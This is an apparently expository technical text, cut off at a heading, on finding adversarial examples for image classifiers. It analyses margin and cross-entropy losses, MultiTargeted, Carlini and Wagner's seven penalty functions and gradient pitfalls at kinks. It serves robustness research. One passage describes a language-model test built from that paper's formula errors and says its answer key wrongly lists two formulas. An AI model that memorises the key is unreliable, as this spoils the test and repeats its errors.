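On a linear classifier, each inner problem on the right is the two-class problem again. If w_i is the list of weights for class i, the largest difference that rival i can reach under an L∞ budget is its present value plus ε‖w_i − w_y‖₁. For the two-pixel picture with ε = 0.15:

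| Rival | Rival's logit minus cat's logit | ‖w_i − w_cat‖₁ | Largest difference within the budget | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −1 | 10 | 0.5 | (0.45, 0.55) |
| fox | −2 | 10 | −0.5 | (0.45, 0.25) |

The difference for dog becomes positive, so an adversarial example exists. If both results had been negative, the attacker would have proved that none exists within the budget. Each problem only requires rival i to score higher than the true class. This is less demanding than a targeted attack, because a third class may outscore both and the result is still an error.

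Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the same split to find the smallest change, which moves the input to the nearest of the K − 1 boundaries. For a network with hidden layers, their DeepFool attack replaces the logits with linear approximations at the current point, moves to the nearest approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. This isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. On the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, the L2 norm of DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM, which is designed for L∞ budgets.

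### Cross-entropy does not split

Written with the same differences, the cross-entropy is

CE = log(1 + Σ_{i ≠ y} exp(z_i − z_y))

All the rivals contribute to one sum. The change that is best for one term may be bad for another, so the attacker cannot solve for each rival separately and keep the best answer.

The NP-hard problem MAX-CUT shows how difficult the combined problem can be. In MAX-CUT, the points of a network are divided into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Hazan encodes this as optimising a quadratic function over an L∞ box, and a similar encoding works for the cross-entropy of a linear classifier. Each point i gets an input δ_i between −1 and 1. The true logit is fixed at 0, and each link between points i and j adds two rival classes with logits δ_i − δ_j and δ_j − δ_i. The loss reaches its maximum at a corner, where every input is 1 or −1,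 and the signs of the inputs sort the points into two groups. A link between the groups adds e² + e⁻², about 7.5, to the sum of exponentials inside the loss's logarithm, while a link within a group adds only 2. The corner with the highest cross-entropy therefore gives the largest cut. *Robust Geometric Programming is co-NP hard*, by Chassein and Goerigk, proves a related result for sums of exponentials over a box with one extra linear constraint.

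The attacker can fool this classifier without finding the largest cut. Setting δ_i = 1 and δ_j = −1 for a single link gives one rival class a logit of 2, which is higher than the true class's logit. An adversarial example is therefore easy to find here, even though maximising the cross-entropy is NP-hard.

The encoding uses two rival classes for every link, so it relies on having many classes. With few classes, the loss depends on few logit differences, and Han and colleagues describe how to use this to check only the points that are extreme in those differences. Under an L∞ budget, the number of these points grows as a power of the number of input values. For ten classes and 3,072 input values, there can still be about 4 × 10²³ points to check.

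An attacker who maximises the margin loss also comes close to maximising the cross-entropy. At any point, the cross-entropy lies between max(0, margin) and max(0, margin) + log K. The point with the highest margin loss therefore has a cross-entropy within log K of the maximum, where log K is about 2.3 for ten classes.

### MultiTargeted

PGD on the margin loss can miss an adversarial example even when the classifier is linear. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.15, the margin loss has a second peak at (0.45, 0.25), where fox is the strongest rival but the label is still cat. PGD with small steps ends there from about 7% of the possible starting points. In this example, cross-entropy still rises at that corner when the second pixel gets brighter, so PGD on cross-entropy continues to the dog corner.

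Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, avoid the problem by changing the loss at each restart. Their MultiTargeted attack runs PGD on z_t − z_y, with a different wrong class t each time, until it has tried them all. In the example, the run for dog succeeds from every starting point.

In a test on a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes, MultiTargeted always found an adversarial example in two runs if one existed. Regular PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. PGD never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. A good classifier leaves few wrong classes reachable, so PGD is most likely to fail on the classifiers that look most robust.

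Gowal and colleagues prove that if the logits are linear throughout a convex allowed set, MultiTargeted finds an optimal attack within K − 1 restarts. They state the result for both the margin loss and the cross-entropy, but the guarantee holds only for the margin loss. On the MAX-CUT classifier, for example, each run would move the two inputs of one link, while reaching the highest cross-entropy may require moving all the inputs. The margin loss is the one that matters to an attacker, because its sign determines whether the classifier is wrong.

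In a deep network, the logits are rarely linear across the whole perturbation budget. Robey and colleagues extend the split to arbitrary networks, but each of the K − 1 problems may then have several local maxima. Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with a carefully tuned PGD, using the same number of gradient evaluations, on two networks from Mądry and colleagues and one that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES.

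| Network | ε | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

MultiTargeted's gains on CIFAR-10 are about half a percentage point, but with one restart per rival class it did better than regular PGD with hundreds of restarts. On MNIST, it was slightly weaker than PGD. Gowal and colleagues explain the difference by how linear the networks are. They compared the gradients of the logits at random points around test images and found that these varied little in the CIFAR-10 networks and much more in the MNIST network. When the loss surface has many peaks, it is more effective to use restarts to try new starting points than new rival classes.

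On ImageNet, trying all 999 other classes takes a lot of compute, so Gowal and colleagues targeted only those with the highest logits. Two targets were enough to beat regular PGD on all three networks they tested. The choice of loss also affected the ranking of defences. Regular PGD had shown a difference in robustness between a standard network and a version with added denoising layers, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equally robust. Croce and Hein also target one class at a time in two of the four attacks that make up AutoAttack, running each against nine classes.

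### Networks with one convex score

Convexity can help an attacker in one direction even when the classifier is not linear. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, build networks whose single output is a convex function of the input x. Each layer computes

h_{k+1} = g(W_k h_k + S_k x + b_k)

where h_k is the output of the previous layer and S_k feeds the original input directly into the layer. The output is convex in x if all the weights W_k after the first layer are non-negative and g is convex and never decreasing, as a ReLU is. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) gives the argument layer by layer. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying g to it keeps it convex. The weights S_k can have any sign, because they multiply x itself, which is linear.

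Amos and colleagues built these networks to make predictions by minimising the output over part of the input, for example to fill in missing pixels. Training them is still a non-convex problem in the weights.

To turn such a network into a classifier, let the label be A if the score is positive and B otherwise. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) meets the conditions, so take the score |x| − 1. An attacker given the input x = 1.4, with label A and a budget of 0.5, has to lower the score. This is a convex problem, and gradient descent reaches x = 0.9, where the score is −0.1 and the label is B. An attacker given the input x = 0.2, with label B and a budget of 1, has to raise the score. The score peaks at both ends of the allowed interval, reaching 0.2 at x = 1.2 and −0.2 at x = −0.8. Gradient ascent fails from any starting point below zero, which is 40% of the interval, because it climbs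 to the lower peak, where the label is still B.

The inputs with label B form a convex set, because the points where a convex function is at or below a given level always do. An attack that starts outside this set has to find a way into it, while an attack that starts inside may have to search all the extreme points of the perturbation budget to find a way out.

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use this asymmetry for defence. In spam filtering, attackers try to make spam look legitimate and have no reason to do the opposite, so only the label spam needs protection. Pfrommer and colleagues give that label to inputs with a positive convex score g. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so a change within an L∞ budget ε can lower the score by at most ε‖∇g‖₁. The label is therefore safe against every change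 smaller than

g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₁

For a linear score this is the exact distance from the two-class solution, and for a convex score it is a lower limit. The attacker can therefore search reliably for an input outside the class, and the defender can prove a minimum distance to any such input. The same argument gives no guarantee for inputs with the other label, because a convex score can rise faster than its tangent.

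Requiring a class of pictures to form a convex set is restrictive, so Pfrommer and colleagues first pass each picture through a simple fixed function that adds each pixel's distance from its average value as an extra input. They then divide the guarantee by the largest factor by which the function can stretch a distance. Their guarantees were competitive with those of other methods on two-class tasks including malware detection and telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10.

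### The shapes of the main losses

The difference between two logits is linear, so it is easy to optimise in either direction. The margin loss is a maximum of such differences, which makes it convex, with flat pieces that meet at kinks. The DLR loss of Croce and Hein has a different shape. Its purpose is to stay the same when the logits are rescaled, and its formula is

DLR = (max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

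where z_π1 is the largest logit and z_π3 the third largest. As long as the order of the logits does not change, this is one linear function divided by another, with a positive denominator. The condition DLR ≥ c is then the same as requiring the numerator to be at least c times the denominator, which is a linear inequality. The same applies to DLR ≤ c. A function with this property is quasilinear: along any straight line it never rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

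Quasilinear functions need not be convex. When the logits of the true class, the strongest rival and a third class are (1, 0, −1), the DLR loss is −0.5. At (1, 0, −3) it is −0.25. At the midpoint, (1, 0, −2), it is −0.333, which is above the average of the two ends, −0.375, so the loss is not convex. It is not concave either, because between (1, 0, −1) and (3, 0, −1) it falls from −0.5 to −0.75, and its value at the midpoint, (2, 0, −1), is −0.667, which is below the average of −0.625.

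| Loss and direction | Shape in the logits | Finding the optimum on a linear classifier with an L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to a target, minimised | Convex | A convex problem |
| Cross-entropy to the true label, maximised | Convex | NP-hard in general, exact for two classes |
| One logit difference z_i − z_y, maximised | Linear | A closed formula |
| Margin loss, maximised | Convex, made of linear pieces | K − 1 closed formulas |
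| DLR loss, maximised | Quasilinear while the order of the logits is fixed | One linear program for each choice of the top three classes |

The last row uses a standard change of variables to turn maximising a ratio of linear functions into a linear program. Attackers who use the DLR loss on real networks run PGD on it instead.

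## Finding the smallest change: penalty methods and seven loss functions

The smallest-change problem requires the network to output the target label t. Like the 0-1 loss, this condition gives a gradient search little guidance. A penalty method replaces the condition with a loss that is high when the attack fails, and adds this loss to the length of δ. A constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

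### The attack of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues minimise

c‖δ‖ − log p_t(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The second term is the cross-entropy to the target label. A bounded version of L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates curvature from successive gradients, solves the problem while keeping each pixel within its limits. A line search then repeats the calculation for different values of c.

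If c is large, any change increases the length term by more than it reduces the loss, so the solution is δ = 0. As c gets smaller, the solution moves away from the original picture, and at some point the label changes. The attacker therefore wants the largest c that still succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the minimum c, which looks like a slip, since a smaller c gives a longer change. Carlini and Wagner put the constant on the loss instead of the distance, so they want the smallest c that succeeds. They also square the distance, and Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) do the same when they describe the 2013 attack in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*. Squaring changes which c gives each solution, but if the loss is convex, the set of solutions stays the same.

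Szegedy and colleagues say that their method would find the exact smallest change if the loss were convex, but that it finds only an approximation because neural networks are not convex. A small linear classifier is enough to test this claim.

### Three classes and a convex loss

Take a classifier with two inputs, which can be any numbers, and three classes: a, b and the target t. For a change δ = (δ₁, δ₂), let the two rivals' logits minus the target's logit be

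z_a − z_t = 1 − δ₁

z_b − z_t = −0.5 − δ₂

Before any change, a leads the target by 1 and b trails it by 0.5. If ties count as success, a change succeeds when δ₁ is at least 1 and δ₂ is at least −0.5. The shortest successful change is (1, 0), with length 1.

The cross-entropy to the target is

log(1 + exp(1 − δ₁) + exp(−0.5 − δ₂))

which is convex in δ. Its slopes are −p_a and −p_b, the negatives of the two rivals' probabilities. At a solution other than zero, these slopes must balance the pull of the distance term, which points straight back to the original input. So δ₁ and δ₂ are in the same ratio as p_a and p_b. Since p_b is never zero, δ₂ is never zero either. The table follows the solution as c falls.

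| c | Solution (δ₁, δ₂) | Length | Cross-entropy to t | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.644 or more | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.464 | a |
| 0.546 | (0.5, 0.157) | 0.524 | 1.153 | a |
| 0.449 | (1, 0.405) | 1.079 | 0.877 | t |
| 0.355 | (1.5, 0.726) | 1.666 | 0.642 | t |

The path first succeeds near (1, 0.405), where the change has length 1.079. This is 8% longer than necessary, although the loss is convex and the table gives the exact minimum for every c. Part of the change pushes b, which was already losing, further behind.

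Each solution is the shortest change that reaches its value of the cross-entropy, because a shorter change with the same value or a lower one would make the sum smaller. But the cross-entropy varies along the boundary of the target region. The change (0.85, 0.32) has the same cross-entropy as (1, 0), 0.958, but a length of only 0.91, so its sum is smaller for every c, even though its label is still a.

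The remark is correct for a linear classifier with two classes. The cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the two logits and equals log 2 everywhere on the boundary. The shortest change that reaches log 2 is therefore also the shortest one that changes the label. With K classes, the cross-entropy on the boundary can be anywhere between log 2 and log K.

Three of the MNIST classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested were softmax models without hidden layers, for which the loss is convex in the input image. The average change that reduced their accuracy to zero was between 0.062 and 0.14 per pixel (root mean square, with pixels from 0 to 1). With ten classes, these figures may still be slightly higher than the true minimum. A quadratic program would give the exact minimum, as it does inside an activation region.

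### Exact penalties

The problem disappears if the loss stops falling once the target has won. Let m be the targeted margin, the largest other logit minus the target's logit, and minimise

‖δ‖ + c · max(0, m)

with c now on the loss. In the example, changing δ₂ does not help, so take δ = (s, 0). Up to s = 1 the sum is s + c(1 − s), and beyond that it is just s. If c is below 1, the minimum is at s = 0 and the attack fails. If c is above 1, the minimum is at s = 1, and it stays there however large c becomes. With the squared distance, the solution is s = c/2 until c reaches 2, and s = 1 from then on.

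A penalty is exact if the penalised problem has the same solution as the original problem for every c above some finite value. For this, the penalty has to be zero everywhere in the target region and positive everywhere outside it. If it kept falling inside the region, as cross-entropy does, a large enough c would push the solution further in than necessary. If it were zero at some point outside, the solution could stop there with the wrong label.

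The penalty must also keep a nonzero slope right up to the boundary. The square of max(0, m) is zero in the right places, but it flattens as m approaches zero, so near the boundary its slope is too small to outweigh that of the distance term. For example, if the boundary is at s = 1 and m = 1 − s, minimising s² + c(1 − s)² gives s = c/(1 + c), which is 0.99 for c = 99 and below 1 for every finite c.

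A smooth function of m can still give the right answer for one particular c. If we replace max(0, m) with softplus, log(1 + exp(m)), and keep the squared distance, the solution is (1, 0) at c = 4 but overshoots to (1.29, 0) at c = 6. A search over c can find c = 4 because softplus has the same value everywhere on the boundary of the target region.

Carlini and Wagner describe the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent, meaning that they have the same solution for some c. In the three-class example, this is true for max(0, m) and softplus, but not for cross-entropy, whose path never passes through (1, 0).

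### The seven functions

Carlini and Wagner listed seven candidate penalties f and compared them in the same attack. They state that each f should be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target label. The table gives their formulas as printed, with the cross-entropy to the target written as −log p_t.

| | Formula as printed | Works on | Convex in the logits? | f ≤ 0 exactly on success? |
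|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −(−log p_t) + 1 | Probabilities | No, but yes with the sign reversed | No |
| f₂ | max(0, largest other p_i − p_t) | Probabilities | No | Yes |
| f₃ | softplus(largest other p_i − p_t) − log 2 | Probabilities | No | Yes |
| f₄ | max(0, 0.5 − p_t) | Probabilities | No | No |
| f₅ | −log(2p_t − 2) | Probabilities | Undefined | No |
| f₆ | max(0, m) | Logits | Yes | Yes |
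| f₇ | softplus(m) − log 2 | Logits | Yes | Yes |

f₂, f₃ and f₄ are convex in the probabilities, but the softmax between logits and probabilities makes them non-convex in the logits. All three are bounded above because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, whereas a convex function of the logits that is not constant must rise without limit along some straight line.

The function f₄ fails the condition because the target can be the most likely class with a probability below one half. At (1, 0) in the three-class example, p_t is 0.38 and the target ties for the highest probability, but f₄ is still 0.12. The shortest change that brings f₄ to zero is about (1.38, 0.65), which has length 1.53.

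Carlini and Wagner cannot have run two of the formulas as printed. Minimising f₁ would lower the target's probability, which the attacker wants to raise. f₅ takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is undefined because p_t is at most 1 and so 2p_t − 2 is never positive. Both formulas are still in the final version of the paper.

In *find bug in paper*, Carlini later used the mistakes to test language models, giving them the seven formulas and asking which ones break the condition. The answer key correctly lists f₁, f₄ and f₅, but it also lists f₃ and f₇, which meet the condition. Softplus is increasing and equals log 2 at zero, so subtracting log 2 puts the change of sign exactly on the boundary. The key does not include corrected formulas.

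The obvious repair for f₁ is to reverse its sign, which gives −log p_t − 1, the ordinary targeted cross-entropy minus a constant. This still fails the condition, because it reaches zero when p_t = 1/e (about 0.37), even if another class has a higher probability. In the three-class example, this happens near (0.77, 0.28), where class a has a probability of 0.46.

The simplest repair of f₅ is −log(2p_t), which is zero at p_t = 0.5. But this differs from the repaired f₁ only by a constant, so the two have identical gradients, and an attacker should get nearly the same results from both. Carlini and Wagner's results for them differ clearly, so at least one must have had another form when they ran it. f₅ may have been max(0, −log(2p_t)), which stops falling once the target has half the probability, but this is a guess.

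### What the comparison found

Carlini and Wagner tested the functions on 1,000 MNIST images, using a network with 99.5% accuracy and the squared L2 distance. For each image and function, they ran 20 steps of binary search on c, each with 10,000 iterations of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for every pixel. They tried three methods of keeping pixels between 0 and 1, and the results below use a change of variables based on the tanh function. In the average case, the target was a random wrong class. In the worst case, they attacked towards every wrong class and kept the hardest one.

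| Function | Mean L2 change, average case | Success | Mean L2 change, worst case | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| f₂ | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| f₃ | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
| f₄ | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
| f₅ | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
| f₆ | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| f₇ | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

The means include only successful attacks, which makes functions that often fail look better than they are. f₂ has the lowest mean in the average case, but it succeeded on fewer than half of the images, probably the easier ones. Its mean is even lower in the worst case, although the task is harder, because only 18% of its attacks succeeded.

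Among the four functions that always succeeded, f₆ needed the smallest changes. f₇ and f₅ were within about 3% of it in the average case, while f₁, the cross-entropy loss, needed changes 25% larger. But f₁ always produced an adversarial example, whereas f₂ and f₃ each failed more than half of the time, so Carlini and Wagner are too harsh when they call cross-entropy the worst of the seven. They also note that earlier work had suggested it most often.

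The method of keeping pixels valid mattered much more for the weak functions than for the strong ones. When Carlini and Wagner clipped the pixels after each step instead, f₂ succeeded in 74% of average cases rather than 44%, but the mean change rose to 15.06. For f₆, the mean change fell slightly to 3.41 and the success rate stayed at 100%. The seven functions ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

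Carlini and Wagner built their L2 attack on f₆. It needed a mean change of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10 when targeting the easiest wrong class, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. An earlier version of their paper also compares it with the 2013 L-BFGS attack for random targets. On CIFAR-10, L-BFGS succeeded 83% of the time with a mean change of 3.13, while the new attack always succeeded, with a mean change of 0.31. We can't credit the loss alone for that difference, because the new attack also used a different optimiser and several starting points.

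### Why some functions did better

According to Carlini and Wagner, f₁ and f₄ perform poorly because no constant c suits the whole search. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly from the original image to the adversarial one, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep later. To get the search moving, c must be enormous, but it is far too large once the curve steepens, and the distance then has almost no effect on the search. For f₁, they report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about 500,000.

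We can check this in a two-class network. The next table gives the size of each function's slope with respect to the target's logit minus the other logit, first at a target probability of 2⁻²⁰ and then just before the boundary.

| Function | Slope at p_t = 2⁻²⁰ | Slope near p_t = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ with the sign reversed | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| f₂ | 0.0000019 | 0.50 |
| f₃ | 0.0000014 | 0.25 |
| f₄ | 0.00000095 | 0.25 |
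| f₆ | 1 | 1 |
| f₇ | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The explanation works well for f₄. A target with a probability of 2⁻²⁰ is 13.9 logits behind. Suppose each unit of change gains one logit and the attacker minimises the squared distance plus c · f₄. The attacker then needs a c of about 770,000 to get past the flat part of the curve. Near the boundary, this makes the penalty's gradient about 190,000 in magnitude, compared with 28 for the squared distance. With f₆, a constant of 28 is enough for the whole path. The same reasoning applies to f₂ and f₃, which are just as flat at the start.

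It does not work for targeted cross-entropy. When the network is confident in the true class, the gradient of −log p_t in the logits is about +1 for the true class and −1 for the target, close to its maximum size. The slope halves on the way to the boundary, a change small enough for a single c to work easily.

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that untargeted attacks on real networks often failed because the cross-entropy to the true label was almost zero and so was its gradient. Switching to the cross-entropy towards the second most likely class gave a large loss and a usable gradient. On one CIFAR-10 network, untargeted PGD with ε = 4/255 reduced accuracy to 6.26%. Attacking the images it still classified correctly with the targeted loss reduced accuracy to 0.10%. They gave the untargeted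 attack extra random starts to make up for the targeted attack's additional attempts.

The two figures that Carlini and Wagner give for f₁ fit cross-entropy to the true label much better. With two classes, that loss has a slope of 2⁻²⁰ when the target has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, and 2⁻¹ at the boundary. The text under their formulas also defines a symbol for the correct class that none of the seven formulas contains. So the printed minus sign in f₁ may be right and the label wrong. But a loss that ignores the target could hardly have reached every chosen target, including the hardest, in 100% of cases.

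The result for f₇ is another reason to doubt the explanation for f₁. Cross-entropy to the target is softplus applied to the smoothed form of m, while f₇ is softplus applied to m itself, minus a constant. With two classes, the two functions have the same gradient everywhere. If a slope that falls from 1 to 0.5 were a serious problem for the choice of c, f₇ should have performed poorly too, but the changes found with f₇ were less than 2% larger than those found with f₆.

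The earlier version of the paper gives another explanation, closer to the argument about exact penalties. Carlini and Wagner write that an attacker can keep lowering the cross-entropy by greatly increasing the distance, which produces strong but very distant adversarial examples. This happens when c is too large. But f₇ also keeps decreasing inside the target region, and a binary search on c was enough to control it. The remaining explanation is the smoothing, which makes the search lower the scores of other classes even when they are already below the target's. This made the result 8% worse in the three-class example and could have a larger effect with ten classes, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

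With the sign of f₁ reversed and f₅ repaired in either of the ways above, the four functions that always succeeded are convex in the logits, and the three that often failed are not. Carlini and Wagner do not conclude from this that convexity helps, and their experiment alone cannot support that conclusion, because the three non-convex functions are also the only ones that are nearly flat at the start.

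Convexity and flatness are related. Along a straight line in the logits, the slope of a convex function can only increase. A convex loss that falls on the way to the target therefore falls fastest at the beginning, and cannot start with a plateau and drop later. But a non-convex function need not have a plateau. The function log(1 + max(0, m)) is not convex, yet when the target is 13.9 logits behind, its slope is still 0.07, tens of thousands of times that of f₄. Testing such a function could separate the effect of convexity from that of flatness, but none of the seven losses is of this kind.

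### Choosing c

On a real network, the size of the change can depend on c even above an exact penalty's threshold, where every value should give the same solution. Carlini and Wagner ran f₆ on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but the changes became larger as c grew beyond 1.

The guarantee for exact penalties applies to the global minimum, which gradient descent on a network may not reach. Carlini and Wagner observe that with a large c, the first steps go only in the direction that lowers f fastest, regardless of distance. The search could correct for this later on a convex problem, but on a network it may already have settled near a more distant part of the target region. In the earlier version of the paper, starting the search from several random points near the image reduced the mean change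 by 12%, which would not happen if every run reached the global minimum.

They therefore choose the smallest c for which the solution has f ≤ 0. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the best that any c gave, and in 98% it was within 30%. Their L0 and L∞ attacks use a cruder search, starting with a very small c and doubling it until the attack succeeds.

### Asking for more than a tie

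The smallest change ends on the boundary, where the target only just wins. Rounding the pixels to whole brightness levels can undo such a result, and another network may well classify the picture correctly. Carlini and Wagner's final loss has a confidence parameter κ for attackers who want a safer margin:

f(x′) = max(m, −κ)

With κ = 0 this is f₆. With a larger κ, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, and is flat after that. On a linear classifier it is still an exact penalty, but for a smaller region, where the target's probability is at least exp(κ) times that of any other class.

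In the three-class example, κ = 0.5 moves the solution from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0). With κ = 1 it moves to (2, 0.5), which has length 2.06, because the target's original lead of 0.5 over b is no longer enough. The same κ is a weaker requirement on a network whose logits are generally larger.

Carlini and Wagner used κ to test whether adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. They trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, crafted examples against one, and tested them on the other. The success rate rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. They repeated the test with a second network protected by defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened probabilities of another. The examples still transferred, but the attacker needed κ = 40 to reach 100%.

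## Kinks, steps and other failures of differentiability

The penalty that worked best for Carlini and Wagner, f₆, has no gradient where two rival classes tie or at the boundary of the target region. The 0-1 loss lacks a gradient only at its boundary, but its gradient is zero everywhere else, so a gradient search on it never starts. The success of a gradient search depends on the slope on either side of such points and on whether the attacker's software can compute it.

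### Three defects in one dimension

In this example, an attacker starts with a one-pixel image, x = 0.2, and may raise x to at most 0.6. The attacker moves in steps of 0.05, following the sign of the slope of the margin loss. The table gives this loss for three classifiers, each of which misclassifies at least one allowed value of x. In the second row, r(x) is x rounded to the nearest tenth.

| Defect | Margin loss | Slope at x = 0.2 | Slope the software returns | Result |
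|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink | max(x − 0.5, 3x − 1.2) | 1 | 1 | Error at x = 0.45 |
| Step | r(x) − 0.45 | 0 | 0 | Stays at 0.2 |
| Missing derivative | x² − 0.2, computed by an outside program | 0.4 | None | Cannot start |

At a kink, the slope jumps from one value to another, here from 1 to 3 at x = 0.35. Both slopes are positive, so the search passes through the kink. At a step, the loss itself jumps and is flat on both sides, as in the 0-1 loss. A missing derivative comes from the software. Even if the loss is smooth, the attacker gets an error message or no gradient when part of the calculation runs in a program that the software cannot differentiate.

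### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

Libraries such as PyTorch store a derivative for every elementary operation and combine them with the chain rule. At a kink, they have to pick a value for the derivative. For a convex function, the natural candidates are the subgradients, the slopes of lines that touch the graph at that point and never rise above it. For a ReLU at zero, every number from 0 to 1 is a subgradient. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin et al., 2021) reports that PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use 0.

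According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the general rule for convex operations is to use the subgradient with the smallest norm, because it gives the direction of steepest descent. When `maximum` receives two equal inputs, this rule gives each a slope of 0.5, as a developer explains in the forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*. The rule suits minimisation, but an attacker trying to raise |x| from x = 0 gets a slope of 0 and stays there, even though a step in either direction would increase it. Starting from a random point avoids this.

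The library applies its rule to each operation separately, so the slope it returns depends on how the function is written. For |x| at x = 0, it returns 0 if the function is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and −1 if it is written as ReLU(2x) − x. Both values are subgradients, but the library can also return a wrong value. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, whose slope is 1 everywhere, yet the library returns 0 at x = 0.

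Such errors are rare. Bertoin and colleagues cite a theorem that backpropagation returns the true gradient for almost all weights of a ReLU network, whatever slope the library uses at zero. The same reasoning applies to the input. But computers round numbers, so exact zeros do occur. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a small network and ran all of MNIST through each. With 32-bit numbers, the choice of slope at zero changed the gradient on at least one batch of images for 40% of the sets, while with 64-bit numbers it did so for none of them.

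A square root causes more trouble than a ReLU because PyTorch gives it an infinite slope at zero. If an attacker codes the L2 distance as the square root of a sum of squares and starts at δ = 0, backpropagation multiplies infinity by zero and the gradient is undefined. Using the sum of squares directly avoids the problem.

### Switching between two rivals

Of the rival classes, only the highest-scoring one affects the margin loss. In the two-pixel classifier, the loss has gradient (−5, 5) while dog is ahead of fox and (−7.5, −2.5) while fox is ahead of dog. An untargeted attack may therefore change direction when the leading rival changes. On a linear classifier, an FGSM-style step that stays inside the budget raises the leading rival's score relative to the true class as fast as possible. Another rival can overtake it only if that rival's relative score can rise even faster, so the search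 never switches back.

In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the largest rival's lead over the target, and the search can switch at every step. Suppose the attacker controls two numbers, u and v, and the leads of rivals a and b are

a: 1 + 2u − v

b: 1 − 2u − v

Raising v lowers both leads, while changing u lowers one and raises the other. Starting from (0.1, 0), with steps of 0.1 times the gradient, u alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 while v rises by 0.1 each time. The larger lead falls steadily from 1.2 to zero in twelve steps. The search zigzags to v = 1.2, although v = 1 would have been enough with u = 0. Smaller steps make the zigzag narrower.

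### Smoothing the margin loss

f₇ uses softplus to round off the cut-off at zero in f₆, but keeps the maximum over rivals. The table compares the mean L2 changes that Carlini and Wagner found with the two functions on MNIST, for three ways of keeping pixels valid. Every attack succeeded. The easiest target is the wrong class that needed the smallest change.

| Handling of pixel limits | f₆, random target | f₇, random target | f₆, easiest target | f₇, easiest target |
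|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip after each step | 3.41 | 3.43 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Clip inside the loss | 4.11 | 4.14 | 2.18 | 2.21 |
| Change of variables with tanh | 3.47 | 3.53 | 1.94 | 1.96 |

The two functions perform almost equally well in every row, and the smooth one is usually slightly worse. The kink at zero does little harm even though the best solution lies on it. For example, s² + 4·max(0, 1 − s) has its minimum at s = 1. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 alternates between about 0.95 and 1.055, so every second point is a successful attack, and smaller steps bring these points closer to 1.

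The comparison does not test whether smoothing the maximum over rivals would help. The usual replacement for the maximum is

(1/T) · log Σ_{i ≠ t} exp(T z_i)

which exceeds the largest rival's logit by at most log(K − 1)/T. With ten classes, the error is up to 2.2 for T = 1 and up to 0.022 for T = 100. At T = 1, softplus of this smoothed margin is the targeted cross-entropy, which also pushes down rivals that have already lost. At T = 100 the function bends so sharply at a tie that a search with ordinary steps zigzags much as before. Neither version removes the kinks that the ReLUs produce inside the network.

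### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

Clipping after each step works well with plain gradient descent, but Carlini and Wagner warn that it can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because these carry over part of earlier steps without accounting for how clipping changed the input.

Clipping inside the loss means replacing f(x + δ) with f(clip(x + δ)) and leaving δ unconstrained. This creates flat spots. If a pixel's value reaches 1.3, the network receives 1, and small changes to δ at that pixel don't change f. If the attacker also measures the distance on the clipped picture, no gradient moves the pixel back into range. This method needed changes about 20% larger than clipping after each step did.

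The change of variables replaces each pixel of the altered picture with

½(tanh(w) + 1)

and searches over w, which can be any number. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smoothed form of clipping that gets rid of the flat spots, but some flatness remains. The slope of the pixel's value v with respect to w is 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for mid-grey, 0.02 at v = 0.99 and zero for pure black or white. Many MNIST pixels start at exactly those extremes, where w would be infinite, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the range slightly.

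### Distances that need their own method

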